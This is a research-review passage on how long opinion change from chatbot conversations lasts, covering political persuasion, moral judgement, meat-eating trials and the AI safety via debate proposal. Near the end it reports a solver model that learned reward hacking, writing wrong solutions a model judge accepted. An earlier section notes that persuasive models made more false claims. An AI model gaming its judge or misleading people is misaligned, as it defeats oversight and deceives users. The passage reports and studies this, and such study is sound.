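About a month after conversations with language models, between a third and three fifths of their effect on political opinions remained. That share is far larger than for television advertisements and similar to that for newspaper opinion pieces, but it seems to be well below the share for debunking dialogues.

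The effect can't have gone on shrinking at its early rate. If each month left 40 percent of the previous month's effect, only about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The observed remainder was 14 percent, more than a thousand times as much. Some of the follow-ups came after five months instead of ten, but even if all of them had, only 1 percent of the effect would remain, or 0.13 points, which is below the bottom of the interval.

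At least two curves fit an effect that falls to 40 percent of its original size after one month and 14 percent after ten. In the more obvious one, 14 percent of the effect is permanent and the other 86 percent has a half-life of 17 days, so most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part stays. In the other, the effect loses 65 percent of its size each time the delay grows tenfold, so it shrinks by the same proportion between the first month and the tenth as between the tenth and the hundredth. Under this second curve, the whole effect eventually fades, but ever more slowly.

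| Percentage remaining after | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of loss | 40 | 6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fading part plus lasting part | 40 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Ever slower loss | 40 | 24 | 14 | 9 |

The last two curves differ most at three months, and then by only 8 percent of the original effect, or about 1 point. The ten-month follow-up had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and reducing that to half a point would require roughly eight times as many people.

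A greater weakness is that the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. The experiments are more alike than most pairs of studies, since Hackenburg led both, and both recruited people through the same website and asked them about British policies on a 100-point scale. But the one-month figure comes from GPT-4o using eight different styles of argument, while the ten-month figure comes from newer models that all focused on giving information. The later conversations typically lasted 14 minutes instead of about 9, and their immediate effect was almost 50% larger. The newer models' effect may also have faded more slowly from the start.

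If the effect faded at a constant rate, people would have to keep 82 percent of it each month to have 14 percent left after ten months. Even to have 3 percent left, the bottom of the range, they would have to keep 71 percent each month, and none of the studies in the table found more than 57 percent left after one month. So it's fairly safe to conclude that the loss slows down. How much of the effect lasts is much less certain, because the estimate depends on a single follow-up, and no study has questioned the same people after both one month and ten.

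Averages also don't show how the lasting change is distributed among people. If one person in seven kept the full 12.9 points and the rest kept nothing, the effect on an election would be larger than if everyone kept 1.9 points, because a person who moves 2 points on a 100-point scale rarely changes their vote.

### Facts or stories

Deep canvassing produced small changes that lasted for months, while language models have larger immediate effects. The first attempts to combine these advantages were not encouraging. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested eight sets of instructions, randomly assigning one to each conversation. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, the largest of the eight. Telling it to use deep canvassing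 made it significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction, as did telling it to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds.

This is the reverse of the result from door-to-door canvassing, where arguments alone had no effect and stories worked. A language model has no experiences of its own to share, which may explain part of the difference. Asking about the other person's life also takes time that the model could have used to give information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

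Information seems to matter for human persuaders too, at least in writing. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada when a model argued for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation, but by 2.5 points when the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence.

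All of these comparisons use opinions measured right after the conversation. A model that tells stories might have a smaller effect at first, but a larger share of it might last. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose chatbot followed the canvassers' methods, comes closest to testing this. On the index, 57 percent of the effect remained, more than for GPT-4o in Britain. But measured by the share of people who agreed, only 38 percent remained, about the same as in Britain. The two experiments also differed in country, model and subject, so comparing them can't settle whether stories make the effect last longer.

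Models that persuade by giving more information also make more false claims. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the later contest, participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Some of the opinion change that lasts for months may therefore have started with a false claim that the person has since forgotten.

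Chatbots change opinions much more than canvassers do at first, but the difference may be small after several months. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, the reduction in hostility towards immigrants that Kalla and Broockman found in 2020 is 2.4 points, and it lasted at least four months. The effect of the language models in the ten-month study fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The subjects, countries and delays differ, but on these figures a chatbot's lasting effect is about the same size as that of a volunteer who tells a story.

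## Do changes in moral judgement last?

An opinion about a policy combines a judgement of what is right with a guess about what the policy would do. A judgement about a single act, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, involves much less guessing. Changes in such judgements might last longer than changes in policy opinions, because no campaign about the act follows the conversation. But moral judgements also tend to be stable, so one that changes during a conversation may gradually revert.

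### Eight small wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report what they call the first experimental evidence that chatbots can lastingly change moral values. They recruited 53 people (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about a harmless topic such as cats and dogs.

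If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by asking what pressure the person who acted was under or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by raising foreseeable harm or better alternatives. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a side at random. The chatbot was instructed never to reveal which side it was arguing for. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again.

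| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot moved ratings in both directions, lowering them by 0.47 of a step and raising them by 1.25 steps relative to the harmless chats. These shifts equal about 6 and 16 points on a 100-point scale.

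Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew over the two weeks. In their abstract, d ranges from 0.735 to 1.576 right after the conversation and from 1.038 to 2.069 at the follow-up (their results section has 2.269 instead of 2.069). However, the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third surveys. Ratings also fell a little in the control rounds, and relative to those rounds the leniency effect was 0.47 of a step both times. The values of d also depend on what the change is divided by. If it is divided by the average spread of the ratings at the two dates, the strictness effect is 0.95 both right after the conversation and two weeks later.

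### Drifting towards the middle

How much of the effect lasted is also uncertain. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move extreme ratings the same way, as it probably did in the experiment on antisemitic theories. The control averages in the table do not show this movement because they combine high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up.

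Teng and colleagues therefore compared high ratings with high control ratings and low with low. Right after the conversations, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had argued, so drift can't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the persuaded and control ratings shrank, which is the usual sign of a fading effect.

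The control conversations were about pets and similar subjects, so they can't rule out the possibility that simply thinking about the act changed people's ratings. Someone who rates the manager's favouritism 8 and then discusses it for five minutes may think of excuses for him without any push from a chatbot. Walter avoided this problem in his experiment on Ukraine by giving the control group a neutral conversation about the same subject. A chatbot that pushed some people away from the middle of the scale would provide an even better test, because neither drift nor more moderate second thoughts would explain a change in that direction.

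Each participant had both kinds of conversation, so a person's general strictness affected both conditions equally. This allowed a small study to detect an effect. But a conversation can also affect later rounds. After hearing excuses for the manager, a participant may judge the next wrongdoer more leniently, even in a control round.

With 47 people, the estimates are also imprecise. The researchers' combined measure expresses each change as a percentage of the starting rating. After they removed two outliers, the persuasive chatbot's advantage on this measure was 13 percentage points at two weeks. The test statistic implies a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 25 points. By a rough calculation, a study would need about ten times as many people to distinguish an effect that had lasted in full from one that had halved. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

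The acts were minor. Teng and colleagues chose them because people in a pilot study had given them middling ratings without much confidence. A changed rating of a player who passes the ball only to his friends is weak evidence that a chatbot can change what the abstract calls "foundational moral values". Participants could have kept their values and changed their minds only about how those values applied to the player.

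The results on punishment are inconsistent, although a change in people's values might be expected to change their views on punishment too. The combined measure shows a small shift right after the conversations and none two weeks later. When the researchers analysed the arguments for strictness and leniency separately, they found that people wanted significantly more punishment after arguments for strictness, but only at the follow-up. Arguments for leniency made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against a deeper change, because the chatbot had been told to change ratings of immorality, not punishment.

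### Intellectual humility

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* has a larger sample and firmer evidence that its effect lasted two weeks. 200 Americans spent 12 minutes with GPT-4.1, which explained intellectual humility, had them apply it to situations and asked them for examples of their own. A control group of 200 talked about pets, firefighters or the health system. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation and showed no detectable decay among the 346 people who answered all three surveys. Most people changed little, but about 15 percent of the treated group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 5 percent of the control group.

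However, the questionnaire closely matched the lesson. The model taught people to be open to opposing views and to revise their beliefs, and on the questionnaire they reported whether they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Someone who has just learned that humility is a virtue may claim to be humbler without behaving differently, and the study did not measure behaviour.

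Even a real increase in humility would not be a change of moral judgement. Humility is a general trait, and two equally humble people can disagree about whether the teacher was wrong to hit the pupil. More humility could even make a new moral judgement less likely to last, since a humble person should be more willing to give it up when she hears a good counterargument.

### A class about eating meat

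*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined whether human teachers could change a more consequential moral judgement and what their students did afterwards. The researchers divided students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other did the same with an article arguing that people should give money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries.

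About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on purchases. In his earlier research, ethics professors were more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating about as much of it.

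The effect on purchases showed no sign of fading over at least several weeks. Meat was in 47 percent of purchases in the first two weeks after the class and 45 percent over the whole period, though there were too few receipts to rule out some fading. Students did not know that researchers would look at their receipts, so they were much less likely to be trying to please the teacher than they would be in a survey.

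Meat purchases can't replace asking students about their moral judgement again. Students' agreement that eating meat is wrong had a correlation of only −0.13 with their later meat purchases, so a student's opinion barely predicted what she bought. The receipts were a noisy measure because they included snacks and drinks, but some students may also have bought less meat without deciding that eating it was wrong, or kept buying it after deciding that it was.

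*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports the same team's 2019 repeat of the experiment, with 730 students. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent at the start of term to 54 percent a few days after the class. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of all purchases, but did not change among students who had not taken the courses. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat this time, so the effect did not depend on having a vegetarian teacher. Half of the students also watched graphic footage from factory farms, but their opinions changed no more than those of students who only read and talked. The researchers had planned to look for effects after a year or more, but the pandemic interrupted data collection.

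The lesson on charity was much less successful than the one on meat. Students who had read that spending on luxuries is wrong were no more likely to agree than students who had not, and were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending. The article may have provoked resistance or made students realise how much they would have to give up. In either case, meat seems to be an unusually favourable subject for changing students' minds. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable. In 2023 they knew of no other subject on which anyone had directly measured how university philosophy teaching affects behaviour outside the classroom.

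### Three years of meals

The study with the longest follow-up tested a lecture. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) tracked 213 students at a college in Los Angeles through more than 100,000 meals. Some of their economics classes heard a 50-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health, and the others heard one about economic inequality. Over three years, the talk about meat reduced the share of meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points relative to the other group.

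| Reduction in meals with meat (percentage points) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students still at the college | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Students present in all three years | 7.5 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

Much of the apparent doubling of the effect in the first row comes from changes in who was still at the college. The 15 final-year students, who apparently did not respond to the lecture, soon graduated and left the data. Among students who were there throughout, the effect grew only slightly, and the differences between years were not statistically significant.

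An effect that lasts for three years is surprising given the first year's results. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of the lecture group's meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of that year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* also describes a stronger effect in the first semester, but notes that the difference from the control group was still significant over the full year. An effect that fades and then returns is unusual, and chance may have contributed, because the researchers randomised whole classes, of which there were only ten. The lecture group was already eating less meat than the control group before the talk.

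Other attempts to reduce meat-eating have often failed. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that a 20-minute film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate. A meta-analysis of 35 papers, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, includes the lecture trial and still finds no well-validated way to persuade people to eat less meat. Both evaluators of the meta-analysis wanted a more systematic approach, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025).

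If the lecture had a lasting effect, it may have had little to do with moral judgement. Nearly half of the talk was about health, and students also received a list of the plant-based meals in their dining halls. As Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* points out, those meals were always available and cost the same as the ones with meat. A student could switch for her health, find that she liked the food, and keep ordering it for three years out of habit.

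### Moral questions without a follow-up

It is not yet known whether changes in moral judgement last longer than changes in policy opinion. Between a third and three fifths of the change in policy opinion remains about a month after a conversation with a language model. Only 47 people have had their moral judgements measured again after such a conversation, and that was two weeks later. Students in the Riverside classes were asked for their moral opinions only once after being taught, and the three-year trial tracked meals rather than moral judgements.

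These studies include no follow-up on many of the moral questions people argue about most, such as euthanasia, the death penalty and lying to protect someone. Canvassing about abortion had no effect, so it can't show whether a change would last. The studies also did not test general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Deep canvassing has reduced prejudice for months, but this doesn't show that changes in moral judgement would last as long, because feeling warmer towards a group is different from deciding that an act is wrong.

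Researchers also know little about how long changes last in judgements of acts that people confidently condemn. Those judgements may be harder to change, and someone who does change her mind may change it back sooner, because friends and family will keep telling her that she was right before.

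## Why do some changes last while others fade?

The television advertisements for Rick Perry lost their effect within a week, while debunking dialogues seem to have kept most of theirs for two months. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by how hard people think, what they learn, whether they hear a story, what they later remember, and who talks to them afterwards. Most of the evidence for these explanations is indirect, because few experiments set out to compare them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that studies almost always report how much people's attitudes changed but hardly ever measure the mental processes behind the change.

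### Thinking hard

The best-known explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which began as an attempt to work out why some attitude changes outlast others. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a US Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what he would pay under the new rules. He takes what they call the central route to persuasion, which means weighing the arguments. Another listener supports the reform because she trusts the Secretary. This is the peripheral route, which means relying on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, or the number of arguments. Most people fall somewhere in between, depending on how much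 the issue matters to them and whether they know enough, and are free enough from distraction, to think about it.

The model predicts that changes made by the central route last longer, resist counter-messages better and have more influence on behaviour. Someone who has thought an argument through has connected it with other things she believes, and those connections help keep the new attitude stable.

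Broockman and Kalla called this kind of effortful thinking "active processing" when they explained why the effects of the Miami conversations had lasted. In a University of Waterloo psychology thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) argues that conversation in general should encourage active processing, because people have to put their thoughts into words and respond to objections. If so, a conversation with a chatbot should have a larger and more lasting effect than a written message.

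*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with more than 1,800 Americans, in which GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read one message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued with them directly or conducted a motivational interview, a method from therapy that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The researchers expected the generic message to have the smallest effect and the interview the largest. Instead, the two kinds of message and the direct argument had similar effects, and the interview was often the least effective.

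This is only modest evidence against the model. Argyle and colleagues' treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and their study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation was more persuasive than a message, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, those advantages are about 1.2 and 1.6 points, which Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed. They also measured opinions right after the exchange, so they did not test whether the changes lasted.

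In the British follow-up, the conversation had kept a smaller share of its effect after a month than the written message had, which goes against the model.

The contest between AI and expert persuaders is also weak evidence against the model, because the effect of the AI's rapid messages did not visibly fade faster than that of the human experts' messages. The researchers suggest that people may have taken the AI's many arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be a peripheral cue, which is another reason to expect fast fading. A better test would use the participants whose AI partner wrote at human length and speed. They had more time to think, so under the model they should have kept a larger share of their change. But there were fewer than 1,400 such conversations, so the test would detect only a large difference.

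Some evidence favours the model. In Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth, the change lasted only among the people most inclined to think arguments through, although they probably differ from others in other ways too. The dialogue in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* asked people to work out their own examples, and its effect showed no decay after two weeks, but nobody compared it with a dialogue on humility that demanded less thought. In the listening experiment, researchers did make some participants think harder, but this did not make the canvasser's story more persuasive, even five weeks later.

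### Learning something new

On one account, a change in attitude lasts as long as people remember the new information behind it, and fades sooner if the conversation only drew their attention to something they already knew. Suppose a town plans to build a homeless shelter, and a canvasser spends ten minutes talking with a resident about safety. For the rest of the day she may judge the shelter by its effect on safety. By the following week she is thinking about cost and parking again, and her opinion returns to where it was. If the canvasser had instead told her that crime did not rise near similar shelters elsewhere, she could still use that fact to judge the shelter a month later.

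Debunking dialogues fit this explanation well. They give people specific facts, and they lose most of their effect when the model is barred from using facts. In the one experiment with a two-month follow-up, the change lasted. Information also seems to account for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed lowered participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

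However, people can remember a fact after the opinion it supported has faded. Dowling, Henderson and Miller (2020), in *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift*, gave people factual information about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, and questioned them in three waves. Their beliefs about the law stayed relatively accurate. Their opinions of it shifted at first, but within a few weeks had typically drifted back to where they started.

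The distinction between beliefs and attitudes may explain why the two results differ. Whether jet fuel could have brought down a skyscraper is a question about evidence, so someone who remembers the evidence has a reason to keep her new answer. An opinion of the health law also depends on a person's party, her insurance and her views on how much the government should do. Each time she forms an opinion, a new fact is only one consideration among these. New information may therefore be enough to sustain a change in belief but not a change in attitude. The dialogues about antisemitic conspiracy theories are consistent with this, since they lowered belief in the theories without changing the sample's average rating of Jews.

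There is little evidence on whether the effect of mere emphasis fades, which is the other half of the explanation. Coppock's experiment that reminded people of their national or ethnic identity could have tested this, but its retention ratio was too uncertain to show whether the effect faded.

### Stories

Canvassers reduced prejudice for months when they told stories, but had no effect when they only argued. Perhaps people remember stories longer than lists of facts.

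Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) tested this idea with product reviews in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*. In the main experiment, as described in a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, 984 people made estimates about three products. They received a statistic summarising many reviews for one product, a story (a single review with details of the reviewer's experience) for another, and no information for the third. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. The statistics changed beliefs more at first but lost 73 percent of their effect in a day, while the stories lost 32 percent. At those rates, a story has the larger effect after a day unless the statistic's initial effect was more than two and a half times as large.

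This could reconcile the canvassing results with the experiments in which language models persuaded best by giving information. Those experiments measured opinion right away, and stories might have had a larger effect than information later.

Sheen's thesis seems to show that stories can change attitudes for longer than other kinds of argument. In the first of two studies, 632 Americans either wrote a paragraph about whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys or talked for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued that they should. In each conversation, the model either argued from the overall benefit to society, argued from moral duties, appealed to emotion or told a story. Participants rated the idea from 1 to 9 before and after, then again one, seven and eighteen weeks later. All four styles worked at first, but Sheen concludes that only stories still worked after seven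 weeks.

| Style of argument | Change after seven weeks (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.22 | 0.045 |
| Overall benefit | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Emotion | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Moral duty | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the argument had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-value for the story is just below that threshold and the one for the argument from overall benefit is just above it, but the two effects are almost the same size. Sheen found no significant difference in the amount of change between the conditions, including the control group (p = 0.77). Even if none of the arguments had worked, four separate tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 19 percent of the time.

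It isn't even clear that the conversations as a whole still had an effect. After eighteen weeks, support among people who had talked to the chatbot was 0.32 of a step higher than before the conversation, while in the control group it was 0.04 of a step lower. The difference between the groups equals 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would be a good result after four months, but neither this difference nor the one at seven weeks was statistically significant. The thesis attributes the lasting change to active processing. But everyone who heard an argument heard it in a conversation, so the study can't show that conversation made the change last.

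There is therefore good evidence that the effects of stories last over one day, and over several months in canvassing, but not yet in conversations with language models. The debunking experiments also show that the effects of facts need not fade like those of the product statistics. An average rating for an unfamiliar product is easy to forget, whereas a debunking dialogue explains why a fact matters and connects it to a reason the person has just given for believing the theory.

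Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false stories had a substantial effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had little or none. If stories do stay with people, a chatbot that makes up a moving anecdote could do more lasting harm than one that makes up a percentage.

### Forgetting the argument or its source

People often can't say why they hold an opinion. According to Hill and colleagues, a judgement that people update as they hear arguments can last after they forget those arguments, while an opinion they form by recalling arguments should disappear when they forget them.

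Sheen's second study looked for a link between memory and lasting change. GPT-4o argued for legal kidney sales or free trade. A week later, 678 of the 867 participants came back, and those who had talked to the chatbot rated how vividly they remembered the conversation and wrote down one of its arguments. People with more vivid memories had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument had almost no correlation with attitude change (−0.01).

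This is only weak evidence that people keep a new opinion after forgetting the argument for it, because after a week the people who had talked to the chatbot had not changed significantly more than the control group. Much of the variation in their ratings was therefore probably noise, which no measure of memory could predict. The link with vividness could also arise because people remember a conversation better when it has changed their mind. Dowling and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with people still remembering the facts after their change of opinion had faded. Together, the two studies suggest that a change of opinion can last longer than the memory of the reasons for it, or fade sooner.

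The effect of a persuasive message can also grow over time. In the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had a larger effect on opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland first explained this "sleeper effect" by supposing that people forget a source they distrust but remember its message. When he and others tested this, many participants could still name the source weeks later. He concluded that they had stopped connecting the source with the argument, so it no longer came to mind when they thought about the subject (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*).

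Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from studies that measured persuasion at least twice, usually a few weeks apart. They calculated how much agreement with the message changed between measurements.

| Group | Change over time (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Trusted source | −0.21 |
| Source or message that people had reason to doubt | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with messages from doubtful sources rose slightly, but agreement also rose among people who had received no message, so the persuasion did not grow on average. However, trusted sources lost most of their advantage over doubtful ones. This supports the elaboration likelihood model, in which a speaker's reputation is a cue whose influence fades while good arguments keep theirs.

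Persuasion did tend to grow over time, but only when the arguments were strong and the reason to doubt the message was strong enough to cancel their effect at first. It also helped if people learned of this reason after reading the message and were able and motivated to think about what they read. The typical study had only 27 people in the group given a reason for doubt, nearly all of them students, so even the pooled results are weak evidence of how often this happens outside a laboratory.

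These conditions resemble reading a false claim and then seeing a warning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news help briefly, but partisan bias returns with time. The same could happen to people whom a chatbot has misled. However, the corrections that followed GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories should work better than a warning, because they rebutted the false claims.

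### Friends, media and party

After a persuasive conversation, people go back to the same friends, news and political party as before. If these influences return people's opinions to what they were, then the less people hear about a subject after the conversation, the longer the change should last.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The effects of early campaigning decay before election day, and Democrats who came to feel warmer towards Republicans had mostly returned to their earlier feelings within a week. Few laws have divided the American parties more than the Affordable Care Act. The most durable change was in beliefs about old conspiracy theories, which are rarely in the news. But these studies also differ in their methods, participants and measures, so the subject may not be why some changes lasted longer.

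News reaches the control group too, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the measured effect. Friends can shrink it, because they may challenge only the people who changed their minds. A man who says at dinner that he now supports the shelter may have to defend his view, while his neighbour in the control group, whose conversation was about recycling, has no new view to defend.

Changes in opinion also fade when nobody argues against them. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, participants' friends probably had no views on the products, yet the statistics lost almost three quarters of their effect overnight. Conversely, canvassers reduced hostility towards immigrants for at least four months, even though Americans often argue about immigration. People's surroundings may speed up or slow down the loss, but they can't be its only cause.

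### An experiment that would separate them

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how the evidence bears on it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking hard | People keep a change that they have thought through | Change about urban growth lasted only among people who like to think arguments through; the advantage of a trusted source fades | A conversation kept a smaller share of its effect than a written message; fast AI arguments did not visibly fade faster than human ones |
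| New information | A change lasts while people remember the facts behind it | Debunking with facts lasted two months | People remembered facts about a health law but went back to their old opinion of it |
| Stories | The effect of a story outlasts the effect of facts | Stories about products faded more slowly than statistics; canvassers' stories worked for months | Debunking with facts also lasted; four styles of argument about kidney sales did not clearly differ after seven weeks |
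| Memory for the conclusion | An opinion can outlive the argument for it | People who recalled an argument accurately had not changed more than others | Most effects of advertising fade within days, as if viewers had stored no conclusion |
| Surroundings | Change fades fastest on subjects people often hear about | Persuasion early in a campaign decays before the election; warmth towards political opponents fades in a week | Beliefs about products faded overnight; canvassing on immigration lasted four months |

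Several of these explanations could be true at once. A single experiment could measure how much each contributes if it randomised the strategy and followed people for months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* already has some of the data for a first test, since the 36 and 42 percent that remained after a month are averages over its eight strategies. Separate figures for each strategy would show whether the effect of facts faded faster than that of stories.

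A fuller test would use one topic, such as the shelter. A language model would give one group new facts, tell a second group a story and remind a third of something they already knew. Half of each group would also explain the argument back in their own words, while the other half would only read it. Argyle and colleagues have shown that such control is possible. When they analysed the text of their conversations, they found that the four strategies differed in presentation but their core arguments largely overlapped.

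To test why changes fade, researchers could ask participants for their opinions again a day, a month and six months after the conversation. Before the last survey, they could remind half of the participants of the argument. If the reminder restored the change, people had probably forgotten the argument. If it didn't, the change had faded for another reason. The control group would need the same reminder, because the reminder alone might persuade people who had never heard the argument.

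Such an experiment would have to be large. If two strategies each move opinion by 10 points, and one keeps 30 percent of its effect while the other keeps 50 percent, the researchers have to detect a difference of 2 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, they would need about 3,500 people per strategy in the final survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, or half as many if opinions at the start predict later ones well (a correlation of 0.7). Sheen had about 90 people per strategy at seven weeks.

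Testing the effect of people's surroundings requires a different design, because researchers can't assign people new friends. They could instead assign every member of some groups of friends to the shelter conversation, and only one member of others. If friends draw people back toward their earlier opinions, those who were the only one in their group to have the conversation should lose more of their change.

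## Why does a debate verdict need only momentary persuasion?

In AI debate, the judge gives an answer as soon as the arguments end, so a change of mind that fades within an hour can still decide the result, whereas a campaign needs its persuasion to last until election day. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions that people can't answer or check unaided, such as whether a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake.

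In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. For example, if the question is where the judge should go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's instructions might be to pick whichever system "said the most useful true thing". Only one system can win, and training makes both more likely to argue in ways that win.

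The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge can supervise systems that know far more than she does. Irving and colleagues support the idea by proving that, in an idealised debate between perfect players, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in very long games. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

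### The argument from momentary persuasion

The case for worrying about brief persuasion has three premises:

1. The verdict depends only on what the judge believes when she gives it.
2. Developers record the verdict and use it to train the systems or to make a decision.
3. Nobody asks the judge again.

If all three hold, the verdict stands even if the judge's belief later fades. The relevant figure is then the immediate effect, which for conversations with recent language models was 12.9 points, rather than the 1.9 points that remained months later. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build a similar idea into their mathematical model of debate. They propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which has to persuade only until the judge decides.

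### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a verdict can change a model's behaviour even when the judge retains nothing. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge voted eight separate times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75, and training made it more likely to write similar solutions.

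In runs without an opponent, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. The judge did not change during training and carried nothing over from one solution to the next. Its retention ratio was therefore effectively zero, yet its momentary errors had a lasting effect on the solver.

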